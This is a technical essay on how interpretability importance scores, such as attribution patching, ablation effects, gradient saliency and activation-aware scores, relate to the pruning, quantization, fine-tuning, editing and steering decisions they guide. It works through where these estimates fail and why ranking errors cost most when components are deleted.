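# Checking interpretability scores against the interventions they guide

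## Background: components, importance scores and the decisions that use them

Interpretability research studies how a neural network computes its outputs. Many of its methods give each part of a network an importance score, which measures how much that part matters to a behaviour or to the model's loss (the error that training reduces). Researchers use these scores to explain models, and engineers use them to choose which parts of a model to delete, compress, retrain or alter. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues more than 200 papers on locating the parts behind a behaviour and then changing the model through them. Going from locating to changing assumes that a score good enough for explaining a model is also good enough for modifying it.

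### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the incoming vector and adds the result to it, so the vector becomes a running total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final token into a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit has a higher probability of coming next.

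Each layer has two blocks. The attention block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block is a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Each of its neurons computes one number, called its activation, that sets how much of a fixed vector the neuron adds to the residual stream. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so some researchers train an extra network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

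Layers, heads, neurons, rows of weights and learned features are all components: parts that someone can score and change separately. Because heads and MLP blocks add their outputs to a shared total, it is easy to imagine a dial on each of them. Call the dial a gate and its setting m. For a layer with H heads, the residual stream then changes like this:

x_out = x_in + m_1·a_1 + … + m_H·a_H + m_MLP·b

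Here x_in is the stream entering the layer, a_1 to a_H are the outputs of the heads, and b is the output of the MLP block. In an ordinary model, every gate is 1. A gate of 0 removes the component, a gate of 0.5 halves its contribution, and a gate above 1 amplifies it. A component's removal effect is the change in loss or accuracy when its gate goes from 1 to 0. This includes the effect of the missing term in the sum and of any changes in later components, which all take their input from the same stream and may now compute something different.

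### Circuits and contrasting prompts

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, a much-used example, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right continuation is "Mary", and measured performance as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

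Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads. These heads form a circuit, a set of components and connections that supposedly produces a given behaviour. Experiments can refute the claim that a circuit produces a behaviour, and this circuit failed the hardest of the tests that Wang and colleagues set for it.

Researchers can't find a circuit by testing every subset of a model's components or connections, because there are too many subsets. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that a circuit of only 13 connections has 8,192 subsets, and one of 400 connections has 2^400. Researchers therefore usually score components or connections one by one, rank them, and build a circuit from the top of the ranking.

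The scores are often computed from two nearly identical prompts, a clean one that elicits the behaviour and a corrupt one that does not. For the Mary and John sentence, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) replaces the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally", and leaves the grammar and setting unchanged. If Sally gives the drink, Mary and John are about equally likely to receive it, so the logit difference falls to roughly zero.

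Patching uses the pair to test a component. A researcher runs the model on the corrupt prompt and saves the activations. She then runs it on the clean prompt, but overwrites one head's activation with the saved value. If this lowers the logit difference from 4.0 to 3.2, the drop of 0.8 is a score for that head. Patching also works in the other direction, from the clean run into the corrupt one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) defines the patching effect this way, as the performance that the clean activation restores.

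Patching is precise because the two prompts differ so narrowly. A head that only registers English grammar has much the same activation on both prompts, so swapping one activation for the other changes little. But patching can also miss components that matter on both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with prompts about which countries Angela Merkel and Joe Biden lead. Patching between the two finds components that deal with one person but not the other, and misses any that handle political leaders in general. This omission is harmless when studying how the model distinguishes Merkel from Biden, but someone who then deletes every component with a low score could remove ones the model needs.

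Ablation removes a component's information without needing a matching prompt. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, which is the same as closing the gate. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over some set of texts. Wang and colleagues preferred the mean because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the average as a constant offset. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, so a head's output kept the information that a name was present but not which name it was.

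### Faithfulness

Both techniques can also test a whole circuit. The researcher leaves the circuit alone, replaces everything outside it, and checks how much of the behaviour survives. Hanna and colleagues put the result on a common scale, and *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) uses a formula of the same form:

F = (y_circuit − y_corrupt) / (y_clean − y_corrupt)

The three y values measure the behaviour, for instance as logit differences: y_clean for the full model on the clean prompt, y_corrupt for the full model on the corrupt prompt, and y_circuit for the model with everything outside the circuit replaced. With invented values of 4.0 for y_clean, 0.5 for y_corrupt and 3.3 for y_circuit, F = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, so the circuit accounts for 80% of the gap between y_clean and y_corrupt.

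y_circuit depends on how the researcher replaced the components outside the circuit. F is patching faithfulness if she gave them activations from the corrupt prompt, and ablation faithfulness if she set them to zero or to an average. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, compute the two separately in CircuitKIT, their software library for finding, testing and using circuits. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define an ablation, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether the researcher replaces components or only the connections between them.

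F can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, even though it looks like a percentage. It exceeds 1 when the circuit alone does better than the full model, which can happen if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues found such components in GPT-2 small, where some heads lower the logit of the correct name. At the low end, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that 17 of 59 circuits from a fast approximation to patching scored below 0.3 on the data that had produced them, and four scored zero or less. F has no useful value when the full model behaves almost identically on both prompts, because the denominator is then close to zero. CircuitKIT marks such cases as invalid.

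A high F also applies only to one behaviour on one kind of prompt. A circuit with F = 0.95 on sentences about Mary and John may contain nothing the model needs for arithmetic.

### Five interventions that use the scores

Structural pruning deletes whole components, such as heads or neurons, to make a model smaller and faster. The engineer ranks the components by score and removes the lowest. CircuitKIT first sets the chosen components to zero, which saves no memory, then deletes them when it exports the model.

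Mixed-precision quantization saves memory by storing most of a model's weights with fewer bits, which introduces rounding errors. The components with the highest importance scores keep their original precision, and the rest use the lower-precision format.

Selective fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data but updates only the highest-scoring components. This is meant to teach the model the new task without changing its other abilities.

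Knowledge editing changes a fact a model has stored, such as who holds an office. ROME, a widely used method, makes a small algebraic change to one weight matrix in an MLP block, and its successor MEMIT spreads a large batch of edits over several layers. An importance score helps choose which layers to edit.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. In CircuitKIT's version, the engineer collects examples with and without some trait, takes the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets, and adds a scaled copy of that difference at the high-scoring components. A negative scale pushes the output away from the trait.

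### Hard and soft use

To act on a ranking, an engineer needs a rule for picking components from it. A scoring method together with such a rule is a selector. CircuitKIT includes fourteen scoring methods, one of them random, and an engineer can swap one for another without changing the rest of the procedure. The rule normally works within a budget, a fixed share of components that the engineer may keep, protect or train. Pruning budgets are usually given as sparsity, the share of components removed. At 25% sparsity, an engineer pruning the heads of GPT-2 small removes 36 of the 144.

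Interventions can use importance scores in a hard or soft way. In a hard use, the score determines which components are kept and which are removed, and pruning is the clearest example. In a soft use, every component keeps working, and the score affects only how strongly it is weighted, perturbed or trained. Quantization is a soft use because a component with a low score gets less precise weights but still contributes to the residual stream.

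Selective fine-tuning is a soft use, even though its selection rule is often all-or-nothing. Zhang and colleagues write the update as θ′ = θ + M ⊙ Δθ, where θ is the old weights, Δθ is the proposed change, and M is a mask that multiplies the change weight by weight. If the mask contains only zeros and ones, each weight either receives its full change or keeps its old value. The use is still soft because a component whose weights keep their old values goes on doing what it did before.

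Editing and most steering are soft in the same sense, but steering is hard when the engineer silences components outright. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tang and colleagues set Chinese-specific neurons to zero and the model switched its output to English.

### Comparing scores with outcomes

Checking whether a selector chose well requires measuring the model after the intervention. Accuracy retention is the accuracy after the intervention divided by the accuracy before it, so a model that falls from 0.80 to 0.60 has a retention of 0.75. On tests with few answer options, this ratio makes bad results look better than they are. For example, a model reduced to guessing on a balanced yes-or-no test still scores about 0.50, so if its starting accuracy was 0.80, its retention is about 0.625.

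Comparing many selectors at once calls for a rank correlation such as Spearman's rho, which replaces each value in two lists with its position in its own list and measures how well the positions agree. Rho is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two positions. Suppose five selectors rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 by the faithfulness of their circuits, and 5, 3, 4, 1 and 2 by accuracy retention after pruning. The squared differences add up to 36, so rho = 1 − 216/120 = −0.8, and the selector with the most faithful circuit would retain the least accuracy after pruning.

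Patching and ablation are themselves interventions, so there is fair reason to expect scores derived from them to help predict the effects of other interventions, such as pruning. But these methods usually change one component at a time, on prompts about one behaviour, whereas pruning removes many components at once, for every input. Seth and colleagues describe a 2026 audit in which faithfulness and pruning success moved in opposite directions on one model and task. When does a score that explains a model also predict what happens when someone acts on it?

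## What an importance score estimates

An engineer can measure removal effects directly, but each component needs its own run. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, but larger models can have far more components to test. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) treats each neuron at each token as a separate case and counts 2.7 billion of them for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Most importance scores therefore estimate the removal effect, or something related to it, without removing anything.

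### The slope at the gate

Let L(m) be the loss when one component's gate is at m and every other gate is at 1. The removal effect is L(0) − L(1). The derivative L′(1) is the slope of the loss in the intact model, or how fast the loss changes as the gate begins to move. If the slope stayed the same all the way from 1 down to 0, closing the gate would change the loss by −L′(1). Hence the estimate

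L(0) − L(1) ≈ −L′(1)

This is a first-order estimate, meaning it keeps only the first term of a Taylor series. It uses information only from m = 1, where the component is still fully on.

The slope is easy to compute. The component's output is a vector a, and the gate turns it into m·a. Raising m by a tiny amount ε adds ε·a to the output, and the loss changes by that addition times g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. Dividing by ε leaves

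L′(1) = a · g

which is the activation times the gradient. If a = (2, −1) and g = (−0.3, 0.1), then L′(1) = −0.6 − 0.1 = −0.7, and the estimate is that removing the component raises the loss by 0.7. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, yields g for every component at once, so a full set of scores costs about as much as a training step on the same data.

Patching replaces the activation a with another activation a′, whereas removal replaces it with zero. The estimate for patching is (a′ − a) · g, which reduces to −a · g when a′ = 0. This estimate is called attribution patching, and it is the usual fast substitute for real patching.

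### A component with a slope of zero

Suppose L(m) = k(1 − m)² for some positive k. The loss is 0 with the component on (m = 1) and k with it off (m = 0), so the removal effect is k. The derivative is −2k(1 − m), which is 0 at m = 1. The first-order score is therefore 0 whether k is 0.001 or 1,000, so an engineer who prunes the lowest scores first would delete this component early.

The second derivative of the same function is 2k. Adding the next Taylor term gives

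L(0) − L(1) ≈ −L′(1) + ½L″(1) = 0 + ½ · 2k = k

This is exact because a quadratic has no further terms. Another remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several gate settings. At m = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the slopes are −1.6k, −1.2k, −0.8k, −0.4k and 0. Their average is −0.8k, so the estimate is 0.8k. Using more settings brings the estimate closer to k.

One common way to score a component is to patch it and compute the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so it is at its minimum for the intact model. As Hanna and colleagues point out, the gradient there is zero, so a first-order score based on KL divergence is zero for everything in the model.

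Saturation is another cause of flat slopes. An attention head weighs earlier tokens by putting a number for each through a softmax, a function that turns the numbers into positive weights adding up to 1. When only one number changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Suppose that a token's number is 6 relative to the others, which gives it a weight of 0.998, and that patching lowers the number by 8. The weight falls to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. The slope at the starting point is only 0.0025, so the first-order estimate of the drop is 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02. Including the second derivative, which would make the estimate exact for a quadratic, raises it only to 0.10 here because the curve barely bends at that end.

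Slopes can also cancel between inputs. Suppose a component's loss curve is 0.5(1 − m)² + 0.3(1 − m) on input A and 0.5(1 − m)² − 0.3(1 − m) on input B. Removing the component (m = 0) raises the loss by 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B, or 0.5 on average. But the slopes at m = 1 are −0.3 and +0.3, which average to zero, so the component appears unimportant. Taking absolute values before averaging gives 0.3, which probably keeps the component out of the lowest ranks, but the score no longer estimates the average effect of removal. A component that helps on half the inputs and does equal harm on the other half gets a high absolute score, even though removing it would not change the average loss.

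### Relevance, saliency and head importance

Researchers were using gates decades before the transformer. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky (1988) wanted to trim units from small networks, and they called the effect of removing a unit its relevance. Measuring relevance directly would have required a pass through the training data for every unit, so they gave each unit a gate and estimated its relevance as minus the derivative of the error with respect to the gate, evaluated at a gate value of 1.

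Mozer and Smolensky trained their networks on squared error but scored units with the absolute error |t − o|, where t is the target and o is the output. When o is close to t, the derivative of (t − o)² is close to zero, so squared error gives scores that are too small, as in the quadratic example. The slope of |t − o| stays the same size however small the error is. In one test, a network with four binary inputs had to switch on when the first two inputs were on (the rule) and when all four were off (the exception). One hidden unit learned the rule and another the exception. Over 100 trained networks, absolute error gave the rule unit an average score of 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17, a sensible order because the rule unit accounts for 15 of the 16 possible inputs. Squared error gave them 0.029 and 0.033, so someone pruning by it would have deleted the rule unit first. The networks learned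 the exception last, and its larger remaining error dominated the squared-error scores.

Scores can also rank units correctly while misestimating the size of their effects. On a task where one of four inputs was enough to determine the answer, Mozer and Smolensky measured an effect of 5.36 from removing that input but estimated it as 0.46. They used only the order of the scores, repeatedly removing the lowest-scoring unit, retraining the network and scoring it again. On a task with seven inputs, where a suitable pair was enough, this procedure ended with such a pair in all 100 runs, compared with an expected 9.5% for random removal.

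Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, applied the second-order term to individual weights. A network that has finished training is at a minimum of its loss, they reasoned, so the first derivative with respect to each weight is zero and only curvature is left. Their saliency for a weight u is

s = h·u² / 2

where h is the second derivative of the loss with respect to u. For a gate on that weight, s is exactly ½L″(1). Their network for reading handwritten digits had 2,578 adjustable weights, and a full table of second derivatives would have had about 6.5 million entries. They kept only one entry per weight, which meant assuming that the effects of separate deletions add up.

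Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest weights first, and random deletion raised it too much to plot on the same graph. The summed saliencies matched the real increase in loss for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights. After that they underestimated the increase, partly because the deletions interacted and partly because the quadratic approximation was less accurate for larger weights. With retraining, Le Cun and colleagues could delete about 1,500 weights with almost no drop in performance.

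Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put gates on the attention heads of transformers. Their score for head h is

I_h = average over inputs of |a_h · g_h|

and they then rescale the scores within each layer. They call the absolute value crucial, because otherwise inputs with strongly positive and strongly negative slopes nullify each other. The argument in *Optimal Brain Damage* implies that this cancellation can be total. Scaling a head's output has the same effect as scaling its output weights, so if the derivative with respect to every weight averages to zero over the training data, the signed slope of every head does too.

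Michel and colleagues tested a translation model with 16 heads in each attention layer, and BERT, a language model with 144 heads, which they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They first removed heads one at a time. In the translation model's encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, only 8 of 96 heads made a statistically significant difference to BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and removing half of those 8 improved the score. Most layers worked about as well with only one head left, but reducing one layer that links the encoder to the decoder to its best head lowered BLEU by 13.56 points from a baseline of 36.05.

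Next they pruned heads from the whole model, 10% at a time, starting with the lowest I_h. Pruning up to 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's did no noticeable damage, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. Pruning by the gradient-based I_h worked better than pruning by the measured single-head effects, even though they had measured the translation model's effects on the same test set they used to judge the pruning.

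It is odd for an estimate to work better than the quantity it estimates. Noise is a likely reason. Most of the measured differences were a few hundredths of a BLEU point, too small to distinguish from chance, while I_h comes from the loss, which responds to small changes even when the final translation stays the same. The differences were also measured by removing one head from an otherwise intact model, whereas pruning soon involves removing heads from a model that is already missing others.

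### Scores in current use

Most later scores are variations on these ideas. In the table, z_u and z′_u are the clean and corrupt activations of a component u that feeds a component v, and g_v is the gradient at the input of v. The weight w_ij connects input j of a layer to its output i, and x_j is the list of values input j takes over a sample of text.

| Score | Formula | Cost | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
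| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | (z′_u − z_u) · g_v | Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, for all connections | Any change in slope between the clean and corrupt activations |
| EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) | (z′_u − z_u) · average of g_v over blends of the two prompts | About five times as much, with the usual five blends | The slope along each connection's own path |
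| Weight magnitude | abs(w_ij) | No run of the model | The inputs, and everything after the weight |
| Wanda | abs(w_ij) × norm(x_j) | Forward passes over the sample | Everything after the layer |

EAP makes it practical to score all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small. ACDC is a search method that removes connections one at a time and avoids the linear approximation. Seth and colleagues note that it needs a forward pass for each candidate connection.

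EAP-IG mixes the clean and corrupt prompts in varying proportions and takes the gradient at each mixture. It works with KL divergence because it doesn't rely on the gradient at the clean prompt, where KL divergence is flat. But every component's activation changes with the mixture, whereas patching changes one activation directly and the others change only in response. Using more mixtures therefore does not necessarily bring the score closer to the patching effect, and Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's. Across six tasks, EAP-IG's scores correlated better with actual patching effects, always above 0.8. Yet EAP's ranking of all connections agreed more closely with patching, and EAP-IG was generally ahead only among roughly the top 50. This advantage helps someone looking for a small circuit, but probably not someone choosing which low-ranked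 connections to delete.

Weight magnitude takes the least compute of these scores, but it is the least closely related to the effect of removing a weight. *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which presents the *Optimal Brain Surgeon* method, argues that pruning by magnitude often eliminates the wrong weights, since small weights can be necessary for low error. Wanda ("weights and activations") multiplies a weight's magnitude by the norm of its input. A weight of 0.1 on an input with norm 50 scores 5, and a weight of 0.5 on an input with norm 2 scores 1. Deleting w_ij changes output i by w_ij times x_j, so the score equals the size of that change over the sample. It is also the square root of the *Optimal Brain Damage* saliency if the loss is the squared change in the layer's own output. Wanda thus includes curvature without a backward pass, but only for a loss measured at the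 layer, so a weight can score high even if the change from deleting it has little effect on later layers.

### False negatives in larger models

A researcher can easily catch false positives from attribution patching by actually patching the top-ranked components and discarding those that don't matter, but she will miss false negatives unless she patches every component. Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for components with large real effects and low scores in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

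Many of the false negatives in the 12-billion-parameter model were queries and keys, the vectors that a head compares to produce the inputs to its softmax. Their attention weights differed greatly between the original and patched runs, which fits saturation. To correct for this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax with the patched query or key and use the gradient only from there on, which takes less compute than two forward passes.

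The remaining false negatives came from cancellation inside the model. Suppose a component's direct effect, through the residual stream, is 1.00 and its indirect effect, through later components, is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.999 = 0.001, a hundredth of the true value. To reduce such cancellation, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute scores, which takes one more backward pass per layer. The cancellation tended to depend on the prompt pair, so this step helped less when they averaged over many pairs. Attribution patching still beat every other fast method they tried, and the false negatives were a small minority of the important components.

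Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors in models from five families, with up to 9 billion parameters. For each model and task, they averaged the score errors of the five components with the largest real patching effects and expressed the result as a percentage of the range of real effects. They also tested a correction that adds the second-order term for each component, and a version of it that splits the path from the original activation to the replacement into five steps and corrects at each one.

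| Model and task | Attribution patching | With second-order term | With five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On the names task, the one about Mary and John, the single correction more than doubled the error on Pythia-410M, because the replacement was so far from the original activation that the curvature at the starting point was misleading. Neither correction helped much on factual recall. Integrated gradients along each head's own path also left errors of 41% to 64% on factual recall in two smaller models. This is surprising, because averaging the gradients over enough steps must give the true effect. Either ten steps were too few for a very uneven curve, or something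 else made the estimates differ from the measurements.

Such an error can push an important component far down a ranking. In GPT-2, a layer 4 head that detects repeated tokens ranked 7th by real patching effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The reference circuit had 20 heads, so the approximation left this one out. Adding the second-order term moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang suggest dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate, and distrusting any score for which the ratio exceeds 0.3. For this head it was 1.32. The ratio is a crude test in general. On Pythia-410M it caught 89% of the scores that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and about two in three flags were false.

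Most of the error was traced to how the rest of the network responds to the change. Curvature measured at the component itself had almost no correlation with curvature measured through the whole network (r = 0.04), so a neuron's own activation function does not show whether its score is reliable. Across whole rankings, the Kendall correlation between estimated and real effects, which compares the order of every pair of components, ranged from 0.35 to 0.72. The approximation therefore ordered between about 68% and 86% of pairs correctly. All these comparisons use patching between two prompts as their main reference, so they are weaker evidence about deletion.

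### The Gradient-Causal Gap

In *The Gradient-Causal Gap*, Ye (2026) compared a gradient score directly with ablation, using transformers small enough to test every component. Each had four layers, with four attention heads and one MLP block per layer, for a total of 20 components. Ye trained ten models from different random seeds to reverse sequences of three to seven numbers, and ten more to sort them. Ye then tested each model on longer sequences, choosing a length between 8 and 11 numbers at which the model got 20% to 75% of the sequences completely right.

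The gradient score was the norm, or overall size, of the gradient with respect to a component's weights, averaged over 50 batches of the longer sequences. The causal score was the drop in accuracy under mean ablation. On reversal, the two scores' rankings of components had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.73, and the correlations for all ten models were between 0.47 and 0.88. On sorting, the mean was 0.32 and the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.73, with four of the ten below 0.2.

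Ye labels a component a Hidden Hero if it ranks at least six places higher by causal effect than by gradient, and a Gradient Bloat if it ranks at least six places lower. The reversal models had 7 Heroes and 17 Bloats in total. The sorting models had 33 Heroes, mostly in the last two layers, and 36 Bloats, mostly in the first two.

The main pruning result comes from the one sorting model with a negative correlation. Ablating its top two Heroes cut accuracy on the longer sequences from 65% to 33%, while ablating its top two Bloats raised it to 68.5%. In the one reversal model with published pruning figures, accuracy fell from 35.5% to 0.5% without two Heroes and to 8.5% without two Bloats, so components that the gradient overrated still contributed to accuracy. Removing Heroes does damage partly by definition, because Ye picked them for their large ablation effects. The experiment also shows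 that a pruner who trusted the gradient norm would have removed them early.

For Bloats, Ye also reports the accuracy of nine sorting models on sequences of the lengths used in training, and infers that some Bloats are harmless noise and others are circuits that overfit the training data. One model's accuracy fell from 91% to 52%. None of the other eight lost more than 6 points, and five of them improved. It is hard to establish two distinct kinds of Bloat from one large drop, and the paper's tables also give inconsistent counts of Bloats for several of these models.

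Ye acknowledges that the models were tiny, that the tasks were artificial, and that patching might have ranked the components differently. The choice of score matters at least as much. A gradient norm measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights, not the removal effect. If W holds a component's weights and G the gradient with respect to them, then, ignoring biases, the slope at the gate is the sum of the products of their matching entries. That sum can be zero even when G is large, because positive and negative products can cancel. Activation times gradient might therefore have ranked some of the Bloats correctly. It probably would not have ranked many more Heroes correctly, because the sum can't exceed the norm of W times the norm of G. A component with a small gradient norm therefore has a small slope at the gate unless its weights are unusually large.

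## Why the same ranking error costs more when components are discarded

To act on an importance score, an engineer ranks the components, sets a cutoff that fits her budget, and treats the components below the cutoff differently from those above it. Ye's gradient score ranked some important components of the sorting models low. Such an error matters only if it moves a component across the cutoff, and the damage then depends on what the engineer does to the components below it.

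### Regret in a network of four components

Regret is the extra loss from the components a score picked, compared with the best pick of the same size. If S is the set that the score picked and S* is the set of equal size that does the least damage, then

regret = ΔL(S) − ΔL(S*)

where ΔL is the rise in loss after the engineer acts on a set.

Suppose a network has four components, A, B, C and D, with removal effects of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0. Each has the quadratic loss curve k(1 − m)², where k is its removal effect and m its gate. A faulty score ranks them A, D, B, C from lowest to highest, so D is second-lowest when it should be highest. An engineer who discards the lowest two removes A and D, and the loss rises by 2.1. Discarding A and B would have raised it by 0.3, so the regret is 1.8.

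Now suppose she only perturbs the lowest two by 10%, setting their gates to 0.9. Each perturbation costs 0.1² = 0.01 of the removal effect. The loss rises by 0.021 instead of 0.003, and the regret is 0.018. The ranking and the line are the same as before, but the regret is 100 times smaller. The gap closes as the perturbation grows:

| Perturbation (1 − m) | Loss from A and D | Loss from A and B | Regret |
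|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.018 |
| 0.3 | 0.189 | 0.027 | 0.162 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.075 | 0.450 |
| 0.7 | 1.029 | 0.147 | 0.882 |
| 1.0 | 2.100 | 0.300 | 1.800 |

In every row, the score's pick causes seven times as much loss as the best pick, so the ranking is equally bad for every use in relative terms. The error matters less in a soft use only because seven times a very small loss is still small. The curve is symmetric around m = 1, so doubling a component's output causes as much loss as removing it, and amplifying it further causes more.

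The factor of 100 depends on the quadratic curve. If the loss rose linearly as the gate closed, a 10% perturbation would raise the loss by a tenth as much as removal, and the regret would be only 10 times smaller. If the curve were k(1 − m)⁴, which stays flat for longer near m = 1, the regret would be 10,000 times smaller. The example also assumes that the components don't interact, so their separate effects on the loss add up.

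Research on quantization supports both assumptions when the perturbations are small. Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, studied how rounding a model's weights affects its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. They derive that perplexity rises by approximately

α_1·t_1² + … + α_L·t_L²

Here t_l is the size of the rounding error in layer l relative to the size of its weights, and α_l is a constant for that layer. In the example, α_l corresponds to k and t_l to 1 − m. The proof assumes that training has brought perplexity to a local minimum, which removes the first-order terms, and that the curvature has no terms linking different layers. Malinovskii and colleagues checked the curvature assumption on language models and found that the formula predicted perplexity well at 3 to 8 bits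 per weight.

The formula holds only while every t_l is small. Setting all of a layer's weights to zero makes t_l equal to 1, so the theorem does not cover deleting layers. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) treats the theorem as a local justification for reducing errors one layer at a time.

### What happens below the line

Quantization and selective fine-tuning can divide components just as sharply as pruning does. Seth and colleagues' CircuitKIT uses one registry of weight matrices for all three, so an engineer could apply them to the same ranking with the same cutoff. Only pruning would stop D from contributing. In selective fine-tuning, the regret would be whatever improvement the model missed because D was not trained. Whether a use is hard therefore depends on how much the components below the cutoff lose, not on the cutoff alone.

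Even in a soft use, a ranking error can do a lot of damage if the perturbation is large. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) rounded the weights of OPT language models to 3 bits but kept 1% of the channels at 16 bits. A channel here is the set of weights that multiply one input. The table gives the perplexity for different ways of choosing that 1%.

| Channels kept at 16 bits | OPT-1.3B | OPT-6.7B | OPT-13B |
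|---|---|---|---|
| None | 119.00 | 23.54 | 46.04 |
| 1% at random | 109.38 | 24.23 | 42.00 |
| 1% with the largest weights | 98.55 | 22.37 | 48.96 |
| 1% with the largest activations | 16.91 | 11.39 | 10.43 |
| All | 14.62 | 10.86 | 10.13 |

These tests kept every weight in the model. Even so, choosing which channels to protect by weight size instead of activation size made perplexity almost six times as high on the smallest model. On the largest model, it was worse than protecting no channels at all.

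Rounding to 3 bits is so severe because neighbouring rounding levels are far apart. With N bits, the step between levels is the largest weight in a group divided by 2^(N−1), which is a quarter of that weight at 3 bits and 1/128 of it at 8 bits. Each extra bit halves the step and so divides the squared error by four. Under the quadratic model, the same ranking error therefore does about 1,000 times as much damage at 3 bits as at 8.

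Storing a few channels at a different precision is awkward for hardware, so Lin and colleagues developed activation-aware weight quantization (AWQ), which stores every weight at the same low precision but scales the important ones before rounding. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 1, so the 3-bit step is 0.25. A weight of 0.1 is less than half a step and rounds to zero, which deletes it. AWQ can double that weight and halve its input, which leaves their product unchanged. The doubled weight, 0.2, rounds to 0.25, and with the halved input it acts like a weight of 0.125. The error is then 0.025, compared with 0.1 when the weight is deleted.

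Too much scaling makes the other weights less accurate, because a scaled weight that becomes the largest in its group increases the rounding step for the whole group. On OPT-6.7B, doubling the most important 1% of channels lowered perplexity from 23.54 to 11.92, but multiplying them by four gave 12.36.

The full AWQ method scales each channel by its average activation raised to a power between 0 and 1, rather than dividing channels into important and unimportant ones. It chooses the power that keeps the layer's output closest to the original. A power of 0 means no scaling, so the search can drop the activation score in layers where it doesn't help. AWQ reached a perplexity of 11.39 on OPT-6.7B, the same as keeping the best 1% of channels at 16 bits.

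Rounding values to zero can do more damage than the size of the perturbation suggests. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounded a model's activations instead of its weights. One very large activation widens the rounding step for the whole vector, so many smaller values round to zero. In tests on models from four families, random noise of the same size preserved far more of the models' ability to copy and retrieve information from the prompt. Rotating the activation vectors before rounding spreads out the large values, so the rounding error behaves much more like random noise.

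Sathyanarayanan and Xu also used patching to trace the lost retrieval ability to a few dozen attention heads. Keeping those heads at 8 bits did not restore it, even though the damage passed through them.

If rounding usually perturbs a model less than deletion does, quantization should usually do less harm than pruning. In *Pruning vs Quantization*, Kuzmin, Nagel and colleagues (2023) found that quantization did less harm in most of their comparisons, and that pruning might be better only at some very high compression ratios. Those ratios leave so few rounding levels that quantization probably deletes much of the information too.

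### Errors that a rank correlation hides

Scores can have a high rank correlation with removal effects and still lead an engineer to prune the wrong components. Suppose a score ranks 100 components perfectly, except that it puts the most important one tenth from the bottom. That component is 90 places too low, and 90 others each move up by one place. The squared differences add up to 8,190, so Spearman's rho is 1 − 6 × 8,190 / 999,900 ≈ 0.95. An engineer who prunes the lowest-scoring 10% of components will delete the most important one.

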